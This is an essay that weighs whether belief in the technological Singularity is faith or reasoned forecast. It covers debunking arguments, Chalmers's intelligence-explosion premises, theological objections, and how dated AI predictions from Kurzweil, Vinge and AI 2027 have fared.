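Suppose that, before considering what anyone else believes, we give the Singularity a probability of 20 per cent. Suppose also that the belief would become popular in 80 per cent of cases where it is true and in 60 per cent of cases where it is false, because wishes do much of the work either way. Out of 100 imaginary worlds, the Singularity is coming in 20, and people widely expect it in 16 of those. It isn't coming in the other 80, and people widely expect it in 48 of those. We know that we live in one of the 64 worlds where the belief is popular, and it is true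 in 16 of them:

0.20 × 0.80 / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.16 / 0.64 = 25 per cent

The popularity of the belief has therefore raised its probability only from 20 to 25 per cent. If wishful thinking made the belief equally popular whether it was true or false, the probability would stay at 20 per cent. Even a completely successful debunking would thus return the probability to 20 per cent, not reduce it to zero. For popularity to count against the prediction, the belief would have to spread more easily when it is false. Swapping the 80 and the 60 gives about 16 per cent, but a critic would need to explain why the swap is reasonable.

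Suppose we find independent evidence that is ten times as likely if the Singularity is coming as if it isn't. This raises the probability from 25 to 77 per cent. Someone who ignored popularity and started from 20 per cent would reach 71 per cent. The two results differ by only six points, so the debunking argument depends almost entirely on its fourth step, the claim that no such evidence exists.

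### The charge of faith

The best-known philosophical defence of that claim is Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*. Selmer Bringsjord, who works on AI and logic at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, wrote this abstract with Alexander Bringsjord, and the two expanded it into a chapter with Paul Bello of the US Office of Naval Research. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012) ask how anyone can justify believing in an event that is momentous, that nobody can see, and that lies far from the present. Their model is the Resurrection. They allow three possibilities:

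- Rationalism requires a logically valid argument for the event, with premises that are at least probable.
- Empiricism requires someone to have perceived the event or being directly.
- Fideism is the view that one ought to believe in the event despite having little or no evidence.

"Probable" is the lowest positive grade on a scale they borrow from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. The grades above it are "beyond reasonable doubt", "evident" (as when you see a coffee cup in front of you) and "certain". The grade below it is "counterbalanced", where a rational person wouldn't bet either way.

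Bringsjord and his co-authors then ask whether vastly superhuman machines will arrive within a century. Nobody has perceived such a machine, so empiricism can't support the belief. They find the main argument for the belief valid but hold that it doesn't meet the rationalist standard, and conclude by elimination that believers are fideists. They say this doesn't mean the Singularity won't happen.

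Their first objection to the argument is that human-level AI isn't certain. One can suppose without contradiction that human minds are "infinite-time Turing machines", idealised computers that can complete infinitely many steps, and that artificial minds will be ordinary computers. In that case AI could never equal us. This is correct, but one can also suppose without contradiction that there will be no elections next year, and logical possibility doesn't make either supposition probable. The weakest form of rationalism they recognise doesn't require certainty, so the dispute is about whether the premises are probable.

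Vinge replied that pure rationalism isn't much use outside mathematics. He wrote that people who plan for the future have to imagine several scenarios and then watch for signs of which one is coming true. He didn't mind if some entrepreneurs had a little faith, since without it there would be fewer failures but also fewer inventions.

In 2011 Bringsjord and Bringsjord argued against the Singularity by pointing out that "a sharp toddler" could use language far better than any computer. That was a fair point at the time, but First Things' *The Singularity Has Already Happened*, an essay in an American religious magazine, observes that language models have since passed the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. By the same reasoning, these models must count in the prediction's favour. A belief that can gain and lose support in this way needn't rest on faith,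 though some people may have adopted it too early or for bad reasons.

Krüger considers the charge of fideism too sweeping and polemical. The charge does group together people with very different reasons, and it works better against particular claims. Proudfoot gives the good example of Kurzweil, who holds that a person is a pattern of information and survives if the pattern does. Kurzweil also admits that if someone copied his mind into a computer while he was alive, the copy would not be him, even if he were then destroyed. This contradicts his theory, yet he writes that "despite these dilemmas" he still accepts it. Proudfoot compares this to Voltaire's definition of faith as believing what seems false to our understanding.

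Uploading also faces a logical problem. Suppose a woman dies and engineers make two copies of her pattern. If each copy is the woman, then the two copies are the same person, even if one lives on the Web and the other in a robot near a distant star. In a comment on Proudfoot's chapter, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen called such reasoning nitpicking, because everyday ideas of identity are vague and tolerate exceptions. He thought that personal identity depends on continuity, so gradually replacing the parts of a living body might preserve the person. But he rejected the promise that machines could bring back people who died decades ago, because their continuity has been broken. Immortality by uploading therefore has serious problems that would remain even if superintelligence arrived.

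### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

The argument that Bringsjord and his co-authors criticise is Good's, in a version from *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010):

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human being.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human being.
3. If there is, there will soon be superintelligence, which is as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.
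4. So there will be superintelligence.

Chalmers expects human-level AI "within centuries" and each later step within decades of the one before. Every premise also has the condition "absent defeaters", meaning nothing stops intelligent beings from using their abilities to build more intelligent ones. Defeaters include wars and other disasters, lack of interest, and deliberate prevention.

Chalmers gives two arguments that human-level AI is achievable. The brain seems to be a machine, and engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain would have no real understanding. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, because a system that acts superintelligently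 will transform the world whether or not it understands anything.

The argument from evolution is the weaker of the two. Evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, and we would never notice, because intelligent observers exist only on planets where it succeeded. Chalmers accepted in his reply that it was best to give this argument a secondary role.

The second premise depends on whether the method that produces human-level AI can be extended. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but, as Chalmers points out, getting better at it doesn't make our children more intelligent. A perfect simulation of a brain would likewise be no more intelligent than the brain itself. But engineers can usually improve a machine learning program or train it for longer. This makes the second premise quite plausible, and more so now that machine learning is the method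 in use.

The third premise, Good's loop, rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle, and the philosopher David Thorstad has since argued that the assumptions about growth are implausible.

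The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and complained on the IEET website that Chalmers had "consistently refused to define" his terms. The published paper does define them, though only by comparison with people and mice, and it assumes that intelligence can be measured on one scale. Chalmers also offers a version without that assumption. It requires only some ability, such as programming, that people can use to build systems with more of that ability. Other abilities will then grow too if they are closely enough tied to it.

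Little of the utopia follows from this version of the argument. Chalmers thinks an explosion in programming ability would more plausibly lead to an explosion in scientific ability than in the capacity to be happy. Even if all his premises are true, they leave open whether people would be immortal or content, or would still exist.

The argument also needs all three premises to be true. If we give each premise a probability of 70 per cent, assuming the ones before it hold, the chance of reaching superintelligence is about 34 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 73 per cent. Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. So his argument supports taking superintelligence seriously but gives almost no support to Kurzweil's dates.

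In his reply, Chalmers sorted the 26 articles that the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* had published about his paper. About four firmly expected a singularity, and another eleven or so leaned that way or were sympathetic. Seven firmly rejected it, but only three of those engaged with his premises in any detail. In one of the three, Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful mathematical class. Chalmers answered that superintelligence doesn't require a more powerful class. Bringsjord hadn't ruled out that mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class as ordinary computers, along with machines much more intelligent than Einstein.

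None of Chalmers's premises mentions a wish, a new body or the meaning of history. Someone who accepted all of Geraci's account of Moravec and Kurzweil would still have to find a fault in one of those premises to reject Chalmers's conclusion. The fourth step of the debunking argument therefore fails as a general claim, though it is much closer to the truth when applied to resurrection and endless bliss. As another reader in the LessWrong discussion suggested, critics who think the prediction is probably false should just give their arguments against it.

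### Ten differences from religion

Many believers in the Singularity resent the comparison with religion. By 2012 someone, presumably a believer, had added to Wikipedia a list of differences between the Singularity and the Rapture. Some of these differences apply to Kurzweil's version of the Singularity, and some only to other writers' versions.

| Claimed difference | Kurzweil | Other writers |
|---|---|---|
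| Rational argument | Mostly, but he keeps a theory of identity that he can't reconcile with his own answers | Good argues throughout |
| Nothing supernatural | Holds | Fails for Tipler, who identifies the final state with God |
| Uncertain outcome | Hardly: an intelligent universe is our "destiny" | Holds for Good, who allowed for utopia or extermination |
| Humans cause it | Holds | Mostly holds, though Tipler thinks the cosmos requires it |
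| Its nature depends on what people do | Only in part: war and depression don't slow the trend | Holds for Yudkowsky: the first builders' choices matter |
| No privileges for insiders | Holds as an intention | Doubtful for Moravec, who expects slow adopters to be "eaten" |
| No religious trappings | Fails: he writes of spirit and God | Holds for Good, apart from jokes |
| No revenge on unbelievers | Holds | Holds |
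| No human-like gods | Doubtful: he expects "infinite love" | Fails for Tipler, whose machines feel obliged to resurrect us |
| Based on evidence | Holds for computing, hardly for immortality | Vinge also relied on hardware trends |

Of these differences, only rational argument and evidence bear on whether the forecast is right. It is to Kurzweil's credit that he wishes unbelievers no harm, but that doesn't make his forecast more accurate. The religious trappings don't matter much either, and Kurzweil jokes about them in *The Singularity Is Near* with a picture of himself as a street-corner prophet of the end. His arguments and evidence are better for his claims about computers than for those about eternal life. Krüger grants that Kurzweil and Moravec at least appear to use criteria that others can check.

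The ninth difference raises a problem that the list's author may not have noticed. Tipler argues that superhuman machines will resurrect us because "honor thy father and mother" is a universal moral principle. Proudfoot replies that this is a human attitude, and that such machines may feel no more obliged to us than we do to millipedes. Anyone who makes this reply can't also be confident that the machines will share our values, so removing human-like gods from the prediction makes a good outcome less certain.

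### What counts as a religion

People can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether belief in the Singularity is a religion, because they define religion differently. David Chidester, a historian of religion, defines it very broadly, as working out what it means to be human in relation to what people regard as more or less than human. He has applied this approach to baseball, Coca-Cola and rock and roll. Moravec's idea of uploaded minds easily fits the definition too, but we learn almost nothing about whether a belief is reasonable by calling it religious in such a broad sense.

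The philosopher Boris Rähme uses a narrower definition of religion, which requires a commitment to supernatural beings or to impersonal processes with a moral purpose, and concludes that transhumanism is an ideology and not a religion. That seems right for people who want better prosthetics. Kurzweil is a harder case, because he thinks evolution is moving towards infinite beauty and love, which sounds rather like such a process. The sociologist Amarnath Amarasingam looks instead for charismatic leaders, authoritative texts, mystique and a vision of salvation, and classes futurology as a new religious movement. Lincoln Cannon founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association, so embarrassment about religion can't explain his view. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011), he holds that the Singularity is not in itself a religion but is compatible with religious views.

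William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, defined religion in 1902 by what individuals feel, do and experience in relation to whatever they consider divine. He thought mystical experiences are hard to put into words, seem to reveal some truth, don't last long, and come over people as if from outside. Scholars who recently applied this to transhumanists suggest that some of them have such experiences. They describe a Mormon transhumanist who, after a medical emergency in childbirth, felt love and gratitude towards the machines that had kept her and her son alive. On this approach, whether transhumanism is religious has to be judged person by person, and a reader who merely finds Kurzweil's graphs convincing isn't religious.

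James also argued that we should judge religious experiences by their fruits, not their roots, and made fun of doctors who thought they had disposed of St Paul's vision by calling him an epileptic. This is a good answer to the genetic fallacy, but it doesn't help us assess a forecast. By fruits he meant changes in a person's life, and expecting the Singularity in 2045 could make someone braver and kinder even if the prediction is wrong.

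### The theological objection

Many religious critics object instead that the Singularity would be the wrong kind of salvation. In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. It warns that people who look to AI for something greater than themselves risk making a substitute for God. According to the note, they end up worshipping humanity itself rather than AI, and humanity becomes enslaved to its own work. The note mentions predictions of superintelligence without assessing whether they will come true, and its warning would apply equally if AI never improved again.

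An essay in First Things argues that "transcendence cannot be engineered." It draws on the French thinker René Girard and holds that the only true singularity has already happened, when God became human in Christ, but that this doesn't excuse anyone from preparing for a world with superintelligence. The essay accepts that the machines may arrive and objects only to the hope that they will bring the New Jerusalem.

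Earlier theologians and scholars of religion made related objections. Geraci and Robinson recount that in 2002 Noreen Herzfeld, who works on computing and theology, argued that the promises of digital immortality conflict with most of what Christians mean by transcendence. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson later criticised transhumanism from a Jewish perspective. She finds it contradictory to promise transcendence through engineering, because what is truly transcendent is in principle beyond our knowledge.

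These objections would still apply even if all of Kurzweil's predictions came true. If Kurzweil were alive and healthy in 2245, Herzfeld could still say that he had received a great deal of time and not what Christians call eternal life. A failed forecast wouldn't prove her right either. The First Things essay comes close to a prediction in its claim that attempts to bring about heaven on earth without God are "doomed to catastrophic failure". This is part of the same objection if it means that such attempts leave people spiritually worse off, but if it means that the projects will collapse or cause disasters, it is a forecast and needs evidence.

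Christian transhumanists disagree about salvation too. The Christian Transhumanist Association holds that God's mission includes renewing creation and that Christ calls people to take part, partly by working against illness and death. On this view, a scientist who slows ageing is no more a rival to God than a surgeon is. The comparison is persuasive for medicine, which churches have long supported, but it works less well for uploading, which, unlike most surgery, comes with a promise that people will no longer need God's help.

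Mormon transhumanists have a further reply that most Christians can't use, because the Mormon church already teaches that human beings can become gods. A Catholic who rejects that teaching will also reject the reply, but she could still agree completely with a Mormon transhumanist about when superintelligence will be built.

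## The record of dated predictions

Anyone can check a prediction once its date has passed, whether or not it resembles a religious one. By December 2026, many of the dates predicted for thinking machines and for the steps leading up to the Singularity had passed, and several people had scored the predictions. Their scores are good evidence about how far to trust the next predicted date, but much weaker evidence about whether the predicted event will ever happen.

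### Dates within a lifetime

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, gave a talk in Austria called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Some of her colleagues, all men, seriously expected to load their minds into computers. According to one colleague, Rodney Brooks, she found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted uploading, and compared their predicted dates with the years in which they would turn seventy. The years matched for every person. If Brooks's account is right, the predictors were choosing dates that suited them, as someone making a debunking argument would need to show.

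Maes didn't write up the talk or keep her data. Her claim is well known mainly because *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, quotes Brooks on it. Kelly named a law after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau: most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them. He also collected predictions of the Singularity. In about half of them, the predictor would live to see it if he lived to 100. This is a much weaker result than the one Brooks remembered.

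The cases are mixed. Vinge, born in 1944, fits the pattern because he turned seventy near the middle of his predicted window of 2005 to 2030. Kurzweil fits it less well because he will be 97 in 2045, the year he predicted.

A predicted date within one's lifetime may not reflect a hope of rescue. A woman of forty who thinks engineers need another twenty years will expect to see the result, however she feels about death. Comparing people of different ages is more revealing, because if predictors wanted to be rescued in time, the old would give much nearer dates than the young. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of -0.017, practically zero, between age and predicted waiting time in a large collection of predictions of human-level AI.

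Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used an earlier version of this collection in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* to test whether people expect AI to arrive at about the time they would otherwise die. They could estimate the predictor's lifespan in 55 cases. The predicted date fell within five years of the expected death in only 12 of these, or 22 per cent.

These tests count against the idea that fear of death shapes predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. They don't refute Maes, because she asked about uploading. As AI Impacts points out, uploading might save a person from death fairly directly, while human-level AI would not. Fear may well have influenced the predictions of the people she studied, but we can't tell without her data.

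### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Two researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had compiled the collection by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. They found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if a prediction gave a range, and the year in which the chance reached 50 per cent if it gave probabilities. Some required judgement. If someone wrote in 2000 that AI would arrive "during this century", the prediction could be recorded as 2050, the middle of the range, or 2100, its end.

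Gaps of fifty years between predictions were quite common. The most popular prediction was that human-level AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 34 of the 95 dates (36 per cent) in Armstrong and Sotala's count. The usual explanation is that a researcher who promises AI in twenty years gets credit for doing important work and will probably have retired before anyone can say the promise was false. Armstrong and Sotala considered the clustering only weak evidence for this.

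By 2012, fifteen of the predicted dates had passed without human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala thought it significant that these failed predictions had waiting times similar to the rest. But a prediction made in 1970 for 2070 could not yet have failed, so the failed group was bound to contain mostly short waits. The collection also couldn't contain a success, because nobody had built human-level AI. It can therefore show that people's predictions had been too early, but not how often such predictions come true.

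The paper's best-known result was that experts did no better than anyone else. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this result rests on a mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had compared 62 "experts" with 33 "non-experts" using a spreadsheet column that actually recorded whether each prediction relied on expert authority or gave other grounds. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks each appeared in both groups, so it is not surprising that the groups' predictions were similar.

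Grace divided the predictors into four groups as a rough substitute for a proper comparison, and Armstrong worked out how long each group expected to wait. Of the people working on general AI, 54 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27 per cent of other AI researchers, 47 per cent of futurists and 13 per cent of everyone else. The groups are small, so the exact percentages mean little. But the difference between the two kinds of researcher makes sense, since people who think general AI is close are more likely to work on it. Because of this difference, a survey of "experts" can give quite different dates depending on which experts are invited.

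There is good reason to expect even real experts to do badly at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala draw on psychological research which found that experts are most reliable when they make similar judgements repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, while someone who predicts human-level AI for 2040 makes the prediction once and waits decades.

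They also separate progress by "grind" from progress by insight. Managers can estimate fairly well how long a large project will take if it mostly needs money and labour, but mathematicians seldom guess when someone will solve a famous problem. Many predictors simply calculated when computers would match some measure of the brain, such as its operations per second. This assumes that AI is a matter of grind, and a surprising number of them never defended that assumption.

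Forecasters now get feedback more quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that asked people to predict a single year of progress. Someone who takes part every year can learn whether she usually overestimates or underestimates progress, which nobody could learn from a single prediction about 2040.

### Good and Vinge

Good's prediction failed, since nobody built an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and nobody had built one by December 2026 either. But he had said only that it was more likely than not, so the failure counts less against him than it would if he had been certain.

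Vinge's prediction is harder to judge. He wrote in March 1993 that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. The thirty years ran out in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. He was wrong if "the means" includes knowing how to build such an intelligence. If it only requires computers and methods that would produce one with further work, he may have been right, and we won't know until someone succeeds or the methods stall. He also predicted that the human era would end shortly afterwards, which has not happened so far.

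Vinge's wider range for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence runs to the end of 2030, so that prediction is still open. He also expected symptoms along the way, such as the automation of increasingly skilled jobs. Programming is an obvious example in 2026. Such automation makes his prediction somewhat more credible, but machines could take over much skilled work without ever becoming superhuman in every field.

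### Marking Kurzweil

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and marked them himself. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. By "essentially correct" he meant that they would probably come true within a couple of years. Counting these as correct gave him a success rate of 86 per cent.

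Kurzweil had given himself an even higher score that January. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), by the science journalist John Rennie, reports that he counted 108 predictions in the same book and rated 102 of them (94 per cent) as correct or essentially correct. The number of predictions also depends on how one divides up his sentences.

An outside assessment, *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), split the chapter into 172 statements for volunteers to rate on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine volunteers gave 531 ratings, of which 42 per cent were "true" or "weakly true", 46 per cent were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, was harsher, with 30 per cent of ratings on the true side and 57 per cent on the false side.

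Armstrong allowed Kurzweil two extra years and didn't penalise obvious predictions, but he told the volunteers not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous. They had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood by it, and whether that reader could have profited from believing it.

In 2020, 34 volunteers assessed the predictions for 2019 in the same way, this time divided into 105 statements. About a quarter of their assessments were on the true side, and about half were flatly "false". All the volunteers who assessed the claim that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into people's eyes rejected it. The prediction rated most accurate was that society would still have an underclass.

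Three predictions for 2009 show why the judges differed so much. One was Kurzweil's prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings. He marked it correct, citing phones in shirt pockets, music players worn on sleeves and a jacket with special pockets for gadgets. But a phone carried in a pocket isn't embedded in the clothing. Hearing aids and at least one running shoe did contain computers, so "weakly false" seems fair.

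Kurzweil also predicted that people would create "the majority" of text by speaking to a computer. He rated this prediction "partially correct" because good dictation software had reached phones in December 2009, though he admitted in the same paragraph that people didn't create most text this way. By Armstrong's rules the prediction is false, because "the majority" is unambiguous. Kurzweil gave himself credit because the technology existed, but he had predicted how much people would use it.

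The third prediction was that the best supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second. In 2010 IBM was still building such a machine, due to start work in 2012. It would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest one running in 2010. One critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil said it was off by a few years. Both had a point, because when a quantity doubles every year, a prediction that is eight times too high is only three years early.

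This helps to explain why Kurzweil rates his own record so highly. He has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. If one passes in 2033 instead, Kurzweil argues, he will lose the money, but his picture of the future will still be "essentially correct", because his critics think he is wrong by centuries. That is a good answer to someone who says no computer will ever pass, but not to anyone who relied on the date. Kurzweil himself says that most inventions fail because of bad timing.

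We also can't tell whether an outside score of 42 per cent is good, because nobody marked a comparable list by another forecaster under the same rules. Armstrong thought even 30 per cent was much better than chance, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at judging his own accuracy. Many of the predictions also depend on shared assumptions. Several of the worst failures for 2019 rested on the assumption that virtual reality would be everywhere, so they are roughly one mistake repeated.

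When Kurzweil was wrong, he was usually too early, and his twenty-year predictions did worse than his ten-year ones. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software, including speech recognition and translation. If that pattern continues, his dates for intelligent machines deserve more trust than his dates for new bodies and endless life.

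### When the date passes

The most precise date in this literature is Friday 13 November 2026, which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated in 1960 from the growth of world population. It passed quietly, and nobody had made major sacrifices because of it. People who have given up a great deal for a prediction may react differently when it fails. The classic study of them is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

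*When Prophecy Fails*, by Leon Festinger and two colleagues, describes a small group near Chicago led by Dorothy Martin, who said she received messages from beings in space. Based on these messages, she predicted a great flood on 21 December 1954 and told believers that a flying saucer would rescue them first. The researchers' observers joined the group by pretending to believe. According to the book, the saucer failed to come at midnight, and some hours later Martin reported a message that the group's faith had saved the world. Members who had avoided publicity then began calling newspapers.

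Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. The believers had given up jobs and possessions, so admitting the mistake would have been very painful. Convincing more people would make the belief seem more likely to be true. He expected this reaction only where people had strong convictions, had acted on them in ways that were hard to undo, and had the support of other believers.

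In 2025 Thomas Kelly challenged almost every part of this story in the *Journal of the History of the Behavioral Sciences*. Using newly unsealed archives, he found that the group had tried hard to win converts well before the date, and that it soon broke up and stopped recruiting after the prediction failed. The researchers had also interfered with the group. They made up psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted helping to bring about the final night's events.

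If Thomas Kelly is right, the group best known for clinging to a failed prophecy largely gave it up. Martin went on receiving messages for decades under another name, so she at least kept her general outlook. The evidence from other cases was already mixed before Kelly's challenge. In 1962 two psychologists described an American Christian group that had spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear war. Its members kept their faith afterwards but made no effort to convert anyone.

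Some groups do save a failed prediction, by moving the date or reinterpreting the event, and both methods are well documented. William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return by March 1844. When that didn't happen, many of Miller's followers accepted a new date, 22 October. After that day passed too, some of them decided that the date had been right but that the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could see it. They became the Seventh-day Adventists. Kurzweil's verdict on clothing and jewellery is a mild case of reinterpretation.

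### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best recent case for comparison is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company automates its programming and then its research. The resulting intelligence explosion produces superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of the two endings, AI kills everyone by mid-2030.

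Later that year the forecasters built a new model with later dates, and newspapers reported this as a postponement of the end. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that AI would probably be able to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and that superintelligence was now expected in 2034. This coverage recalls the Millerites, who repeatedly set later dates for the Second Coming.

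Kokotajlo agreed that progress had been slower than in the story, but added that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". His group, the AI Futures Project, complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the newspapers had compared two different things, the old most likely year and the new median. The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the predicted event has a 50% chance of having happened.

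A forecaster's most likely year and her median year can differ a lot. Suppose she gives 2027 a probability of 20 per cent, 2028 and 2029 15 per cent each, and spreads the remaining half thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is the end of 2029. If a newspaper reports the most likely year this year and the median next year, her forecast will seem to have slipped by two years, although she hasn't changed her mind. In the actual case, the forecast did move later, but by less than the headlines suggested.

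Since then the trend has reversed, and the predicted dates have moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had been late 2029. The AI Futures Project uses this term for AI so good that a leading company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April 2026 he changed the date to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates slightly earlier again.

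The AI Futures Project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the speed in its AI 2027 scenario. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. At 75 per cent, two years in the scenario would take two years and eight months in reality.

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), produced outside the group, also scored the scenario. In April 2026 it rated 27 of the 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, though only 14 of the 27 were confirmed. This is a good record for such a detailed story. But the radical break comes in 2027, and the predictions that could be checked by April 2026 are mostly about the much more ordinary period before it. The scenario could therefore be right about the growth of AI companies and still be wrong about what happens when machines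 take over the research.

### A test for revised dates

A forecaster who uses evidence well should sometimes move her predicted date earlier and sometimes later, because if she already knows she will probably postpone it next year, she should postpone it now. Whether her dates move in both directions therefore helps to distinguish ordinary updating from the defence of a failed prophecy. So does whether she admits her errors, judged by what her words originally meant.

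*AI 2027* does fairly well on both counts. Its dates have moved later and then earlier. It admits that, contrary to its story, China had not merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and that American AI companies were not yet as secure against criminals and insiders as it had expected. It names its forecast of public attention to AI as its biggest error, because the survey chosen to measure that attention showed no increase.

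After admitting the error about public attention, they wonder whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seems to them much more prominent than it was a year ago. They may be right, but Kurzweil could say the same about many of his misses. They also now state that all their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. It is reasonable to ask what would happen under that assumption, and they say openly that they had been unclear about it, but it also gives them a ready explanation for any date missed after new regulation.

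Kokotajlo was struck that three methods led to nearly the same date. They were based on how much AI speeds up programmers, AI companies' revenue and the length of the tasks AI can complete. The agreement is less impressive because he chose the inputs for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that the authors may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

Kurzweil does worse at admitting errors, acknowledging 3 in 147 predictions. His dates have hardly moved in either direction, which is to his credit in one respect, because he hasn't kept the predicted event permanently twenty years away. In 1999 he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, a date that was thirty years away then and is about three years away in December 2026.

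A forecaster can keep moving a predicted date back in good faith. Suppose she thinks that superintelligence, if it hasn't arrived yet, has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any given year. Each January she will give it about even odds of arriving within seven years, so her date moves back a year every year until it arrives. For the first few years, she need not have made any mistake. After thirty years she should reconsider her estimate, because if it were right, there would be only about a 4 per cent chance of waiting that long.

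The test also assesses how people hold a belief, not whether it is true. Miller's followers could have admitted every error and moved their dates both earlier and later, and the prediction that Christ would return in 1844 would still have been false. A stubborn forecaster can also be right. But people who admit their errors are easier to learn from, which matters when nobody has a long record of success.

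### Earlier prophets were wrong

Many critics argue that because past predictions of the end of the world failed, the latest one is wrong too. In a 2024 post about "the coffeepocalypse", Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, tried to understand how this argument is supposed to work. The title refers to a story, popular among people who make light of fears about AI, that rulers once feared the social effects of coffee. A single false alarm shows only that such fears can be mistaken, which nobody denies. Alexander replied that people have also worried about things that did happen, and asked how we know that AI isn't one of them.

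Alexander has a stake in this, since he later co-wrote *AI 2027*, but his reply works against anyone who argues from one or two colourful examples. It works less well against someone who has counted, because a long list of failures with no successes is evidence. The difficulty is deciding what belongs on the list. Statisticians call such a list a reference class.

For a list with no successes, Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so the estimated success rate is never exactly zero. The first row of the table is based on an assumed two hundred failed dates for the end of the world, and the last three rows use the unadjusted scores.

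| Reference class | Record | Chance for the next prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Dates for the end of the world | None of 200 right | 0.5 per cent |
| Dates for human-level AI that had passed by 2012 | None of 15 right | 6 per cent |
| Kurzweil on 2019 | About a quarter of assessments on the true side | 24 per cent |
| Kurzweil on 2009, first group of volunteers | 42 per cent of assessments on the true side | 42 per cent |
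| *AI 2027*, as of April 2026 | 27 of 53 confirmed, ahead or on track | 51 per cent |

The highest answer is about a hundred times the lowest, and the Singularity arguably belongs in every row. A critic who has read Geraci will choose the top row and an engineer one near the bottom, so both can arrive at roughly the answer they already believed.

The early AI researchers' failed predictions are a much more relevant warning than Miller's, because one cause of their failure may still be at work. Miller failed because the Book of Daniel doesn't contain a timetable for the nineteenth century, which has no bearing on whether a program can design a better program. The AI researchers failed partly because their computers were tiny, which is no longer true. But they also underestimated how hard the remaining problems were, and people who expect superintelligence in two years could be making the same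 mistake.

Even the relevant failures are better evidence about the dates than about the event. In 1935 American researchers tested two polio vaccines, and both failed badly. Someone who then dismissed every later promise of a vaccine would have been right for nearly twenty years, until Jonas Salk's vaccine worked in 1955. If an event eventually happens, the predictions that set its date too early will already have failed.

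Past predictions of human extinction could only have a record of failure, because nobody would be left to record a success. That doesn't excuse the failed predictions of a utopia, such as the resurrection of the dead expected in 1844, because people would have been there to see them come true.

The record justifies the wider margins of error that Armstrong and Sotala recommended. A forecaster who was sure of 2045 should allow for 2100 or never, but also for dates before 2045. Critics sometimes treat uncertainty as if it were a reason to expect a long wait.

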